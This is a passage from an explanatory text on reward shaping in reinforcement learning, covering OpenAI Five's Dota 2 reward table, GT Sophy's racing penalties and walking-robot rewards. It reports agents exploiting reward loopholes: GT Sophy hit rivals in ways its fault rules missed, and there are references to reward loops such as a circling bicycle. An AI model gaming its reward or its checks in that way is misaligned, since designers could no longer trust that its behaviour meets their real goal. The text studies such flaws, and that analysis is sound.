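The ancient is the main building in each base, and the match ends when either one falls. The Aegis is an item that brings a dead hero back to life once; a team gets it by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Mana is the energy that heroes use to cast spells, and the courier is a unit that carries items from the shop to heroes. Denying means killing one's own creep so that the enemy cannot get the last hit.

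The negative rewards for killing an enemy hero and for a last hit, both of which are good play, avoid counting the same success twice, because the gold and experience gained have their own reward terms. If a kill brought 300 gold and 200 experience, to use made-up amounts, those terms would add 1.8 and 0.4, and the correction of −0.6 would lower the total from 2.2 to 1.6. For last hits, Berner and colleagues give the total after the −0.16 correction as about 0.4, so the gold and experience from a typical creep must add about 0.56.

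Some terms give part of their reward gradually. For a building, the agent earns two-thirds of the reward as the building loses health and the last third when it is destroyed. For a barracks, that is 4 during the attack and 2 at the end. An agent that damages a barracks and then retreats still earns some reward, so it can learn that attacking was worthwhile.

The health term counts the last part of a hero's health more heavily than the first. Health at fraction x of the maximum has the value

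(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2,

and the agent receives twice the change in that value. Falling from full health to half costs 0.56, while falling from half to zero costs 1.44, on top of the penalty of 1 for dying. The team chose this curve once and never tuned it.

Including a behavior in the reward table did not guarantee that the agent became good at it. OpenAI Five earned reward for every last hit, but OpenAI reported that the professional commentator Blitz, who watched test matches in June 2018, judged its last-hitting to be about that of a median player. OpenAI took this as a good sign, arguing that the agent was giving up gold to group up and attack towers, as professional teams often do.

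### Subtracting the enemy's reward

The amounts in the table were adjusted before the agent received them. The first adjustment subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. If one hero gets a last hit worth 0.4 and nobody else earns anything, the enemy average is 0 and the hero keeps the 0.4. The average on the hero's own team is 0.08, so each of the five enemy heroes loses 0.08. The two teams' totals are then 0.4 and −0.4. In the same way, a win gives each winning hero 5 and each losing hero −5.

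OpenAI's 2018 post explains that the subtraction keeps the agents from finding situations that are good for both sides. This matters in self-play, where the same policy usually controls both teams. If each of the ten heroes got 50 last hits in the first ten minutes, each would earn about 20 from the table, four times the reward for winning. Two teams that had learned to leave each other alone could do this for the whole match, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles. After the subtraction, two teams that farm equally earn nothing from it. A hero still gains by farming faster than its opponents, and now also gains by stopping them.

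### Lowering rewards as the match goes on

Heroes become much stronger during a match. A hero that struggles to kill one creep at the start may later kill a whole group with one spell, so the last part of a match produces far more reward than the first, and training would concentrate on it. To correct this, the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10),

where T is the number of minutes since the match began. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and 0.216 after thirty. Unlike the discount factor, this one depends only on the match clock.

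Before the time adjustment, a barracks earns more than a win, 6 against 5. At 30 minutes, a barracks earns 6 × 0.216, or about 1.3, while a win still earns 5. A barracks is worth more than a win only if it falls within the first three and a half minutes. The shortest match that Berner and colleagues list against human opponents lasted just over 15 minutes, and the humans surrendered.

The intermediate rewards can still add up to more than the win. Each base has six barracks, which at 30 minutes are worth 7.8 in total, more than the win. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a training environment for a much simpler strategy game, uses a similar reward with 10 for winning and 4 for each combat unit produced, so three units are worth more than a victory. *Gym-μRTS* notes that its agents, like OpenAI Five, can earn more from other good behaviour than from winning.

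How far this could distort play depends on what the agent gives up. Suppose a team is certain to win at 30 minutes but could destroy one more barracks first. Late in OpenAI Five's training, each minute of delay reduced the value of a reward by about 7 percent. At that rate, the detour raises the team's return if it takes less than about three minutes. A one-minute detour still raises the return even if it reduces the chance of winning from 100 percent to about 92 percent. Berner and colleagues do not report whether the agent took such detours, and destroying a barracks usually makes winning easier anyway.

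### Sharing rewards within the team

The third adjustment, which the team called team spirit, sets how much each hero shares in its teammates' rewards. If ρ is a hero's own reward and τ is the team spirit, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τ × mean(ρ),

where the mean is over the five heroes on the team. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing. With τ = 0, it keeps the whole amount. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The team's total is 1 in every case.

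The value of τ determines whether a hero is rewarded for sacrificing itself. Suppose a hero's death gives it a reward of −1 and each of its four teammates a reward of 0.5, so the team gains 1 in total. The hero's adjusted reward is −1 + 1.2τ, which is positive only when τ is above about 0.83. At lower values, training discourages the sacrifice even though it helps the team.

Early in training, a high τ makes heroes slower to learn which of their own actions helped, because a hero that plays badly still shares the reward for a teammate's good move. OpenAI therefore gradually raised τ during training, from 0.3 to 1 in the run that produced the final agent.

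Berner and colleagues tested several fixed values of τ in runs of about a week, using much less computing power than the main run. They counted the updates each run needed to reach given TrueSkill ratings. The run with τ = 0 needed the fewest updates to reach ratings below 125, but the run with τ = 0.5 needed the fewest to reach 150 and 175. This supports starting with a low τ and raising it later. The team expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but these runs were too short to test that.

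Other evidence suggests that full sharing was not essential. After the project ended, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final code. Its team spirit had risen only to 0.8 when it was winning over 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. This does not show that 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun also had the advantage of never having to adapt to changes in the game or the network.

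The team also linked a drop in Rerun's skill to this setting. The drop came when Rerun began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. OpenAI Five had received the item only after its team spirit reached 1. The team suspected that passing the item around made individual rewards too erratic to predict.

Blitz said in 2018 that OpenAI Five felt like "five selfless players". The designers had shared the rewards among the heroes to encourage selflessness, but no reward term specified how the heroes should cooperate, for example whom to protect or when to attack together.

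### Loosely based on potentials

Berner and colleagues describe the reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, though they say that method's guarantees do not apply. They do not explain why, but the table suggests several reasons.

The health and mana terms come closest to the potential-based form. They reward a change in a quantity, so the penalty for losing health and the reward for recovering it roughly cancel out. The gold term differs because the agent keeps the reward even after spending or losing the gold. A hero that earns 100 gold, loses it by dying and earns another 100 receives a reward of 0.6 each time it earns the gold.

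The reward also departs from potential-based shaping at the end of the match. Under Grześ's rule, an agent would then give back its accumulated shaping reward, but OpenAI Five keeps what it has earned from gold, kills and towers even when it loses. The time adjustment causes a smaller mismatch, because a hero that loses health and recovers it a minute later regains about 5 percent less reward than it lost.

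The best policy under this reward may therefore differ from the policy most likely to win. The team found a sign of this by accident when a member investigating a failed change to the network replaced 128 of its learned parameters with zeros. The altered agent won about 55 percent of its games against the original. Its shaped reward was about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not found the improvement. They could not explain why setting the parameters to zero worked so well when changing them in other directions made the agent worse.

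### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI tested in both versions of the game whether an agent could learn without the extra terms. In 1v1, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly and made little progress for part of the run. It reached a semi-professional level, with a TrueSkill of 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best 1v1 bot. The best bot took months of work, so the 20-point gap does not measure the effect of the reward alone. The experiment does show that an agent could learn to play 1v1 well without the extra terms.

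In a Reddit question session in April 2019, the OpenAI team member nadipity wrote that a win-or-loss reward had brought some success in the one-against-one game, but that the team had not yet attempted it in the five-against-five game. OpenAI had therefore chosen the detailed reward, trained with it for ten months and beaten the world champions without comparing it with the simplest alternative.

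Berner and colleagues later reported a small 5v5 test in which an agent trained only on wins and losses reached a TrueSkill of 155. On the same scale, a scripted agent that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions scored 254. The win-loss agent's result surprised the team. It played the opening less well than agents with the full reward but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of a match. It also needed far more training than the full-reward baseline to reach the same skill.

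The two runs differed in time horizon as well as reward. The time horizon is roughly how far ahead rewards still carry much weight, and the baseline's was 180 seconds. At that setting, a win 45 minutes away counts for less than a millionth of its full value, so an agent without intermediate rewards would have had almost nothing to learn from at the start of a match. The team therefore gave the win-or-loss agent a horizon of one hour, which raises the weight of that distant win to about 44 percent. But a longer horizon also makes it harder to work out which action deserves the credit, and this may have caused some of the slowdown. A third run, with the full reward and the one-hour horizon, would have separated the two effects.

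*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison in an online strategy game where two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Of eight otherwise identical training runs, four used a win-or-loss reward and four added a potential based on the two players' armies and land. The potential was zero at the end of each game, so the shaping could affect only the learning.

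The shaped agents were slightly behind at first, then pulled ahead. After 24 hours they led by about 150 points of Elo, another rating computed from wins and losses, and won 75 percent of their direct games. After 48 hours the lead had shrunk to about 90 points, but it varied between pairs. In two of the four pairs the agents were level, and in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points.

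Straka and colleagues trained their final agent with only the win-or-loss reward, for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Strong play in a strategy game therefore does not always require a detailed reward, even if one speeds up early training. However, a game of Generals.io is much shorter than a game of Dota 2, at about 730 turns in self-play compared with 20,000 steps.

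The designers still had to help the agent find its first wins, and they did this by choosing the starting positions instead of adding reward terms. A random player rarely captures a base that is 17 or more steps away, so they began training with the two bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved.

### The penalty for leaving a lane

Unlike the other terms, the lane penalty was added to fix a particular habit. At one stage, the agents tended to gather all five heroes in a single lane and fight whoever came along. Berner and colleagues explain that this earned more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the heroes gave up the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. Small changes to the policy made results worse before they could improve them, so the habit persisted.

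As a remedy, the team assigned each hero to a random subset of the lanes at the start of each training game. A hero that strayed lost 0.15 reward per second, and the penalty stopped at a randomly chosen time in the match. The policy could observe its assignment. Early in a match, a hero that spent 33 seconds in the wrong lane lost about as much reward as a win earned. It would have needed a last hit roughly every 2.7 seconds to offset the penalty. The agents therefore had to practise playing separately, and could discover the long-term benefit for themselves.

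Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the lane assignments and found little difference. The assignments were a sensible response to a real problem, but the agent might have learned nearly as well without them. They do not say whether the agents trained without the penalty still gathered in one lane.

One possible explanation is the longer time horizon. OpenAI Five began training with a horizon of about 60 seconds, at which a reward five minutes away counts for less than 1 percent of its value. At 180 seconds, the baseline setting in the team's later experiments, it counts for about 19 percent. A longer horizon gives an agent more incentive to collect the gold it is missing in other lanes. But the team did not test this explanation, and it had changed many other things in the meantime.

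Despite the penalty, OpenAI Five became known for attacking as a group of five later in the match. A team member wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had not explicitly encoded this strategy. This is consistent with the table, which has no term for moving together, although the large rewards for destroying towers and barracks favoured any quick way of doing so. Another team member thought the group attack worked especially well for OpenAI Five because its heroes coordinated their fights closely.

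### A bug that penalised level 25

For a while, the reward function had a bug that gave a large negative reward to any hero that reached level 25, then the highest level in the game. OpenAI reported the bug in the June 2018 post. The agent had already beaten amateur teams with this bug in its code.

This case is weak evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates errors in the reward, because heroes reach level 25 only late in long matches, if at all. An agent that usually won or lost before then would rarely have received the penalty. A bug that penalised the first last hit of every match would have been a much harder test.

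The penalty may also have affected play in ways that did not look like mistakes. Winning quickly avoids level 25, and OpenAI noted at the time that its agent moved from the early to the middle part of the match faster than its opponents. There are also good strategic reasons to play that way, and OpenAI did not report whether the habit weakened after the fix. It compared the old code with a corrected version, but that version also fixed other bugs, including crashes during training, so the comparison could not isolate the penalty's effect. Winning is a poor test of whether a reward function is correct because, as OpenAI concluded, an agent can beat good human players while serious bugs remain hidden.

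### Scripted rules

Programmers wrote rules for some of OpenAI Five's behavior, so the reward did not shape it. Four of these scripted systems remained in the final version. Two used fixed schedules to choose which spells each hero improved and which items it bought. A third kept the most valuable items ready for use, and a fourth controlled the courier. Berner and colleagues thought the agent could have become stronger by learning these things too, but it reached a superhuman level without doing so.

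Hero selection also relied on a separate program. The network had learned to predict which side would win, so OpenAI computed its prediction for all 4,900,896 possible match-ups among the 17 heroes the network could play. The program then chose the hero that left its side best off against the opponent's best reply.

Scripted behaviour can influence learned behaviour. In the summer of 2018, each hero had its own scripted courier, which enemies could not kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers constantly delivered healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. This led to the agent's characteristic high-pressure style. The policy had learned to attack, but the script and the special courier rule made attacking unusually safe. Someone who saw only the matches might have attributed the aggression to the reward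 for towers or to a strategic discovery.

OpenAI switched to a single, vulnerable courier six days before the agent played at The International that August. The agent lost both matches there, although OpenAI did not think the new courier was the reason.

Replacing a script with learning could also make the agent worse for a time. When the policy first controlled when to pay gold to revive a dead hero, it made worse choices than the script had, and the rest of its strategy adapted to matches in which both sides misused the option. The team solved this by using the learned version in a small share of training games and gradually increasing that share. In another experiment, the agent learned to manage its items reasonably well but no better than the script. The team restored the script shortly before the championship match because training had become unstable.

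### Varied training games

The designers also randomised the situations in which the agent practised, varying the line-ups on both teams, the items that heroes bought, and the heroes' starting level, gold, speed and other properties. These changes affect what the agent has a chance to learn, although they do not reward any particular behaviour.

Early in training, the heroes were too weak to kill the monster Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health to a random value between zero and the full amount in each training game. In some games, even weak heroes could kill it, collect the reward and learn that attacking it was worthwhile.

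In July 2018 OpenAI announced that its agent had learned to deal with Roshan, and credited new features and randomisations. The published reward table also gives every hero 5 for gaining the Aegis, nominally as much as for winning. Randomising Roshan's health made early success possible, and the Aegis term rewarded it. This agent therefore had much more help than the 2v2 model that learned to block creeps without a special reward, so its fights with Roshan are weaker evidence of independent discovery.

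### The record against the public

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Two games against one team could not show whether other players might find weaknesses to exploit, as the public had with the 1v1 bot. OpenAI therefore let anyone play against OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April.

The agent played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 percent of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. The total includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, which Berner and colleagues counted as wins for the agent. Many players left when they were losing, and some left as soon as they saw the heroes they would have to play. Without the abandoned games, the agent's win rate would still be 99.0 percent. All the games were limited to the same 17 of the full game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units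 at once.

The record shows that the agent was very hard to beat under those rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agent came to play as it did. Berner and colleagues write that its playing style "is likely influenced by our shaped reward function" and is hard to analyse rigorously. Human players noticed that it moved heroes around the map more often than people do, used powerful abilities sooner instead of saving them, and was more willing to attack with a badly wounded hero.

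The reward table does not show where these habits came from. The health term, for example, penalizes each further loss more heavily as a hero's health runs low, which should make wounded heroes cautious. But a hero with 20 percent of its health left loses only about 1.8 by dying, including the death penalty, while a hero at full health loses 3, so the wounded hero could be bolder. Or the agent may simply have learned to judge accurately which fights its heroes would survive. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have had to train an agent to the same level with a different health term, and each full training run took months.

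## Gran Turismo Sophy: penalties that teach racing manners

A Dota 2 team that destroys the enemy's ancient has won, however it played. In motor racing, fair driving is part of the goal, and officials can penalise or even disqualify a driver who rams rivals out of the way. When Sony AI, a research division of Sony, trained an agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, it therefore needed reward terms that described this part of the goal as well as terms for speed.

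*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that learned from its own driving, without human demonstrations. It set the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second. The team trained it for three combinations of car and track. The hardest track was Sarthe, home of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, where the cars exceed 300 kilometres per hour.

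### The reward terms

The reward was a weighted sum of the terms below. The team tuned the weights by hand for each track.

| Term | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line; nothing while off course | Drive fast |
| Off-course penalty | Time off course × speed squared (plain speed on Sarthe) | Stop the agent cutting corners |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall × speed squared | Keep the agent off the walls |
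| Tyre-slip penalty (not on Sarthe) | Larger the more the tyres slide sideways | Make the car easier to control |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby rival, minus metres lost | Encourage overtaking and defending |
| Any-collision penalty | Fixed amount for contact, whoever caused it | Discourage all contact |
| Rear-end penalty | Squared speed difference on hitting a car in front | Stop the agent bumping rivals from behind |
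| Unsporting-collision penalty (Sarthe only) | Fixed extra amount for contact that was probably the agent's fault | Stop clear fouls without making the agent timid |

The tyre-slip penalty is an ordinary shaping reward, because tyre slip doesn't matter if the car is fast and stays on the track. Sony AI included the collision penalties, however, because it wanted clean driving for its own sake.

No term rewards finishing first. With the team's discount factor of 0.9896 per tenth of a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 35 percent of its value, and one a minute away counts for 0.2 percent. The Sarthe race lasted more than 20 minutes, so a reward for winning would have had almost no effect on most of the driving. The agent won races by making progress and gaining on its rivals.

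When the agent was rewarded for progress without a passing bonus, it learned to follow a fast car in front, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added the bonus, which covers rivals up to 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind. An agent that goes from 10 metres behind a rival to 5 metres ahead earns 15 units, and it loses 15 if the rival reverses the move. They included the loss to prevent reward loops like the circling of Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle.

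Because of discounting, being passed back does not fully cancel the bonus for passing. If the rival passes back after ten seconds, the agent has still earned 65 percent of the bonus in discounted terms. Waiting ten seconds and then passing for good would earn only 35 percent. Wurman and colleagues report that the agent took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving its rival enough room to pass back. Discounting may have contributed to this weakness, but they did not test that explanation.

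### Why fault is hard to write as a formula

The game gave the agent a signal when two cars touched, but did not assign blame. In competitions, human judges called stewards decide who was at fault. Some contact is normal, the rules are ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, including what happens to the cars afterwards. For example, if a driver brakes a fraction of a second early for a corner, the car behind may be unable to avoid a collision, and its driver gets the penalty.

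Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) explains that the team considered training a classifier on labelled examples to identify which car had caused a collision. The team had too few examples, so it wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Under every version of these rules, the agent found ways to hit other cars without being penalized.

### Timid and aggressive drivers

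Simple arithmetic shows why the size of the penalty matters so much. Suppose an overtaking move earns B if it succeeds, while a collision costs C and earns nothing. If the probability of a collision is p, the move is worth

(1 − p)B − pC,

which is positive only when p is below B/(B + C). With made-up values of B = 30 and C = 30, the agent gains from any move with less than a 50 percent risk of collision. Raising C to 270 lowers the limit to 10 percent, and raising it to 2,970 lowers it to 1 percent.

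In early tests, Sony AI penalized its agent for every collision, and the agent sometimes braked too cautiously near opponents or gave way to them. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large penalties. That agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. This made the agent too aggressive, because a collision the rule misses carries no penalty (C is zero), so a move can be worthwhile however likely contact is. Just over a week before the first public event, the agents raced against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked so aggressively that, according to the feedback, officials would have thrown them out of a real event.

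In the remaining week, the team combined the two approaches. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and larger penalties applied to rear-ending and, on Sarthe, to other collisions that were probably the agent's fault. Even the Sarthe rule only approximated a steward's judgement, because it counted every collision in a curve as the agent's fault unless an opponent had hit the agent from behind.

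The any-collision penalty did not make the agent timid again. Sony AI credits this to the agent's better driving near other cars and to better training opponents. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a more skilful driver has a lower probability of collision, p, and so the same penalty leaves more moves worth making.

### Removing terms and changing opponents

Wurman and colleagues tested their collision penalties by removing them, an experiment OpenAI never published for its creep-blocking reward. They trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others without any collision penalties, then raced them in teams of four against copies of the final agent on Sarthe. Both kinds of agent drove notably more aggressively, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. This is good evidence that the other reward terms alone would not have taught the final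 agent its manners.

The opponents that agents met in training also influenced their manners. In another experiment, the team varied these opponents, training five agents against each group. Agents that had trained only against the game's built-in drivers scored moderately and caused many collisions. Those that had trained against accident-prone agents, for which p was high however carefully they drove, learned to keep away from other cars and were uncompetitive.

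The team could not rely on self-play alone for a similar reason. Copies of the agent all brake at nearly the same point, so an agent that meets only copies of itself never learns to allow for a human who brakes early. The final agent trained against the game's built-in drivers and hand-picked, well-behaved earlier agents.

Two other terms also helped. Without the passing bonus, the agent's team scored about 15 of the 39 points in a race, compared with about 20 for the baseline. In solo driving on the Maggiore track, removing the off-course penalty cut the share of laps within the track limits from 98 to 90 percent and made the agent about 0.6 seconds slower per lap, so the penalty helped the agent learn to drive fast as well as stay on the track.

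### The two events of 2021

On 2 July 2021, GT Sophy beat three top players in solo time trials, one on each track, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. That day, four GT Sophy cars also raced a team of four leading Japanese players. The humans won by 86 points to 70, although the agent had been faster on an empty track.

In the rematch on 21 October, the agent's team won 104–52. Wurman and colleagues had made several changes since the July event, including a better training programme, a larger network, better opponents and small modifications to the rewards and observations. They do not separate the effects of these changes. The most important change to the collision penalties cannot explain the improvement, because they had made it before the July event.

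The October agent was much more competitive, but not clearly cleaner. Sony AI counted two collision infractions and one warning for its agents in July, compared with one infraction for the humans. In October, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact in the Sarthe race alone, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

Human judgement also shaped the agent's manners after training. The team saved thousands of policies, filtered them by measures such as lap time and collisions, and had a committee choose the most competitive and best behaved. Test drivers then raced against these. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team chose a policy that started well, then switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. OpenAI's 1v1 bot had also switched between networks. The switch at Sarthe was probably not essential, since a friendly rematch using only the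 starting policy had a similar result.

Some of the agent's tactics had no reward term of their own. In July, two GT Sophy cars overtook two human drivers at one corner by different routes, even though the humans were protecting the inside. The passing bonus rewarded the gain in position but did not specify a route. The agent's use of the slipstream, the low-drag air behind another car, is weaker evidence that it discovered tactics on its own. A retired competitive player had helped the team identify important race situations, and the agent repeatedly practised slipstream passes against cars that followed set paths.

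### A separate value estimate for each term

With so many reward terms, designers can find it hard to tell which one is responsible for a decision. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, offer a method for finding out. Several of them had worked on GT Sophy, but they demonstrated the method on simpler simulated tasks.

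GT Sophy's training used an actor-critic method, in which one network, the actor, is the policy and another, the critic, estimates the return that will follow each action. Suppose the critic predicts 299 for staying behind a rival and 307 for overtaking. The agent should overtake, but the two totals do not explain why. Now split them by term, again with invented numbers:

| Predicted return from | Stay behind | Overtake |
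|---|---|---|
| Progress | 300 | 302 |
| Passing | 0 | 20 |
| Collisions | −1 | −15 |
| Total | 299 | 307 |

Progress is by far the largest component, but it is nearly the same for each action. The passing bonus determines the decision, though the collision penalties almost reverse it.

To obtain such a breakdown, MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output for each reward term. After every step, each output moves towards

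rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′),

where rᵢ is the reward just received from that term and a′ is the action that the current policy chooses in the new state. All the outputs therefore predict the consequences of the same policy. Because the return is a sum, the total value is

Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …

and the actor trains on this total as usual.

They also define a term's influence by comparing the direction in which the critic would adjust an action with and without that term. Because the total is a sum, the difference is how steeply the term's weighted value changes with the action. A term can therefore have a large value but almost no influence, as progress does in the example.

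One of their diagnoses concerns a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The robot was rewarded for moving forward and penalized for falling. Early in training, it often stood still. The decomposition showed that the falling penalty had much more influence than the forward reward, and that the critic predicted almost no reward from moving forward. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so it learned to avoid falling before it learned that walking was worthwhile.

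The remedy was to start the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raise it to 1. Over ten trials, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress early on. The problem resembles GT Sophy's early timidity, when a penalty for a real failure discouraged the agent from attempting the task. For the robot, the problem only slowed learning, since it eventually learned a good policy without the remedy.

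The separate values are the critic's estimates under the current policy, and they can be wrong. They also do not predict what an agent would learn if it were retrained without one of the terms. A designer could use them to find that the rear-end penalty made a car brake, but would need an ablation to find out whether the car would have learned to brake without it.

### Later versions

GT Sophy is now a regular part of Gran Turismo 7. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), version 2.0 arrived in November 2023 with more than 340 cars on nine tracks, and version 3.0 followed in December 2025. Sony AI does not appear to have published the reward for version 3.0, but its researchers have described later rewards in other work.

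*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists eight reward terms for its baseline GT Sophy agent. The terms for progress, track limits, walls and passing remain. The tyre-slip penalty is gone, and two new terms discourage sudden steering changes and frequent changes of steering direction. The team kept the combination of collision penalties it had adopted in 2021, with a fixed penalty for any collision and a larger one for collisions the agent probably caused. The larger penalty grows with the square of the speed difference.

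Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward for an agent that drives from camera images, and published the reward weights in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*. Each metre gained on a nearby rival adds 3, and contact subtracts a fixed 6 plus an amount that grows with the squared speed difference. Gaining two metres therefore offsets the fixed part of the penalty.

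Ma and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write the reward. They asked for an agent that would win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. The model proposed reward functions, the system trained agents with them, and one of the researchers commented on the best agent after each round. All ten runs ended with an agent that stayed within the limits the researchers had set on collisions and time off course, based on GT Sophy's results. Three of these agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy.

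Sony AI's exact formula is therefore not the only one that works, although all 200 generated functions that Ma and colleagues analysed included some term for avoiding collisions. Human judgement also remained important, since only three of the ten runs with comments from a language model instead of a researcher produced an agent that stayed within the limits.

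## Walking robots: gaits that are paid for and gaits that emerge

GT Sophy only had to drive well inside a game. Researchers usually train walking robots in simulation too, where thousands of copies can practise at once and a fall does no damage, but they then run the learned policy on a real machine. Much of a walking reward discourages movement that works only in the simulator, such as jerking the motors back and forth, which would wear out real ones, or skimming the feet along the floor, where real feet could catch on something.

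### One published reward

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to follow a commanded speed and direction over slopes, stairs and obstacles. They simulated 4,096 copies at once on one graphics processor. Training took under 20 minutes, which contained about 34 days of simulated practice. The reward had nine terms:

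| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−error² / 0.25), for horizontal speed | 1 |
| Turning tracking | The same, for turning speed | 0.5 |
| Vertical speed | Squared | −4 |
| Rolling and pitching | Squared | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | Squared joint speeds and accelerations | −0.001 |
| Joint torques | Squared | −0.00002 |
| Action rate | Squared change in the target joint positions | −0.25 |
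| Collisions | Number of knocks to knees, shanks and feet | −0.001 |
| Foot air time | Each foot's time in the air minus 0.5 seconds, summed | 2 |

The team multiplied every reward weight by the length of a time step, so a robot that holds the commanded speed perfectly receives a reward of 1 per second. If its speed is off by 0.5 metres per second, it receives 0.37 per second.

The two tracking terms describe the task. The next six keep the body steady, reduce strain on the motors and discourage collisions. They are only partly shaping rewards, because the robot's owner also wants a machine that doesn't damage itself by shaking. Rudin and colleagues had a weaker reason for adding the air-time term, which was that longer steps look better.

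The real ANYmal walked up and down stairs with the learned policy. The team limited the robot's speed to 0.6 metres per second because the map it built of the ground ahead was less accurate than the map used in simulation.

### The reward for time in the air

Suppose the robot receives the air-time reward once per swing, when the foot lands. The policy acts 50 times a second, so the weight of 2 is multiplied by the 0.02-second time step to give 0.04. A swing of 0.7 seconds then earns 0.008, and a swing of 0.3 seconds loses 0.008. Over a 20-second episode without discounting, four feet that each make a short swing every 0.6 seconds lose about 1.1, while following the speed and turning commands perfectly earns 30. At this weight, the term can affect little more than which gait the policy learns among those that follow the commands about equally well.

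The formula has no upper limit, however, so a designer can easily over-reward long swings. If the weight were a hundred times larger, a robot that lifted one foot at the start of the episode and put it down at the end would earn 4 × 19.5 = 78 for that foot, more than it would earn for perfect tracking. The timing of the reward matters even more. If the robot received the reward at every step while the foot was up, holding one foot in the air throughout would earn 380 at the original weight, and the best policy would be to walk on three legs, if the robot could.

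Later designers limited the air-time term. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026), the reward stops growing 0.2 seconds into a swing, and a swing longer than 0.25 seconds earns nothing. The humanoid reward in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) counts air time only between a minimum and a maximum. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) applies the term, which is meant to discourage shuffling, only while the foot is less than half a metre high.

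The half-second threshold also favours a gait with longer swings. *MARG* (2025) keeps it, with a weight of 1, for a robot that crosses gaps. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) lowers it to 0.175 seconds for another four-legged robot, so a 0.3-second swing is rewarded there but penalised under Rudin and colleagues' formula. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* also penalises differences between the feet's air times, which discourages holding up a single leg, and gives its largest weight to a term that rewards moving the feet in a set pattern.

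Rudin and colleagues did not publish an ablation of the air-time term, so its effect on their robot is unknown. They report that the policy always converged to a trot, but often with faults, such as a dragging leg or an oddly high or low body, until they tuned the reward weights. *DeepWalk* (2021) provides more direct evidence from a two-legged robot. Without a reward for foot clearance, training could produce policies that lifted the feet as little as possible. These walked stably in simulation, but on the real robot the feet generally dragged. When foot height was rewarded, the robot learned to walk on the outer edges of its feet, so the designers had to include the foot's tilt in the term.

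### Gaits written into the reward

Rudin and colleagues left the choice of gait to the agent, but when they applied their method to Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk.

Other designers specify the whole gait. *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020) divides each stride into phases and uses each foot's force and speed to define what it should do in each phase. The foot should be off the ground in the swing phase and still in the stance phase. The robot learns to walk if the two feet's cycles are half a stride apart and to hop if they coincide. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) can get hopping with a smaller change to its walking reward. It replaces the penalty on vertical speed with a reward for upward speed and loosens some limits on the joints.

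*Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes five gaits that share one reward formulation, with different weights, reference movements and extra terms for each gait. Goose-stepping has separate rewards for straight legs, lifted calves and kicks. For jumping, the designers reward a height of about 0.275 metres and add a penalty to prevent small, spurious hops.

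### Jumping and crouching without a reward for either

In simulation, agents have also learned complicated movements that no reward term named, as OpenAI's 2v2 model did with creep blocking. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, rewarded three simulated bodies mainly for moving forward, and varied the ground instead of the reward. Each episode had a new course with obstacles such as hurdles, gaps, walls or low platforms. The four-legged body's reward was

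r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²,

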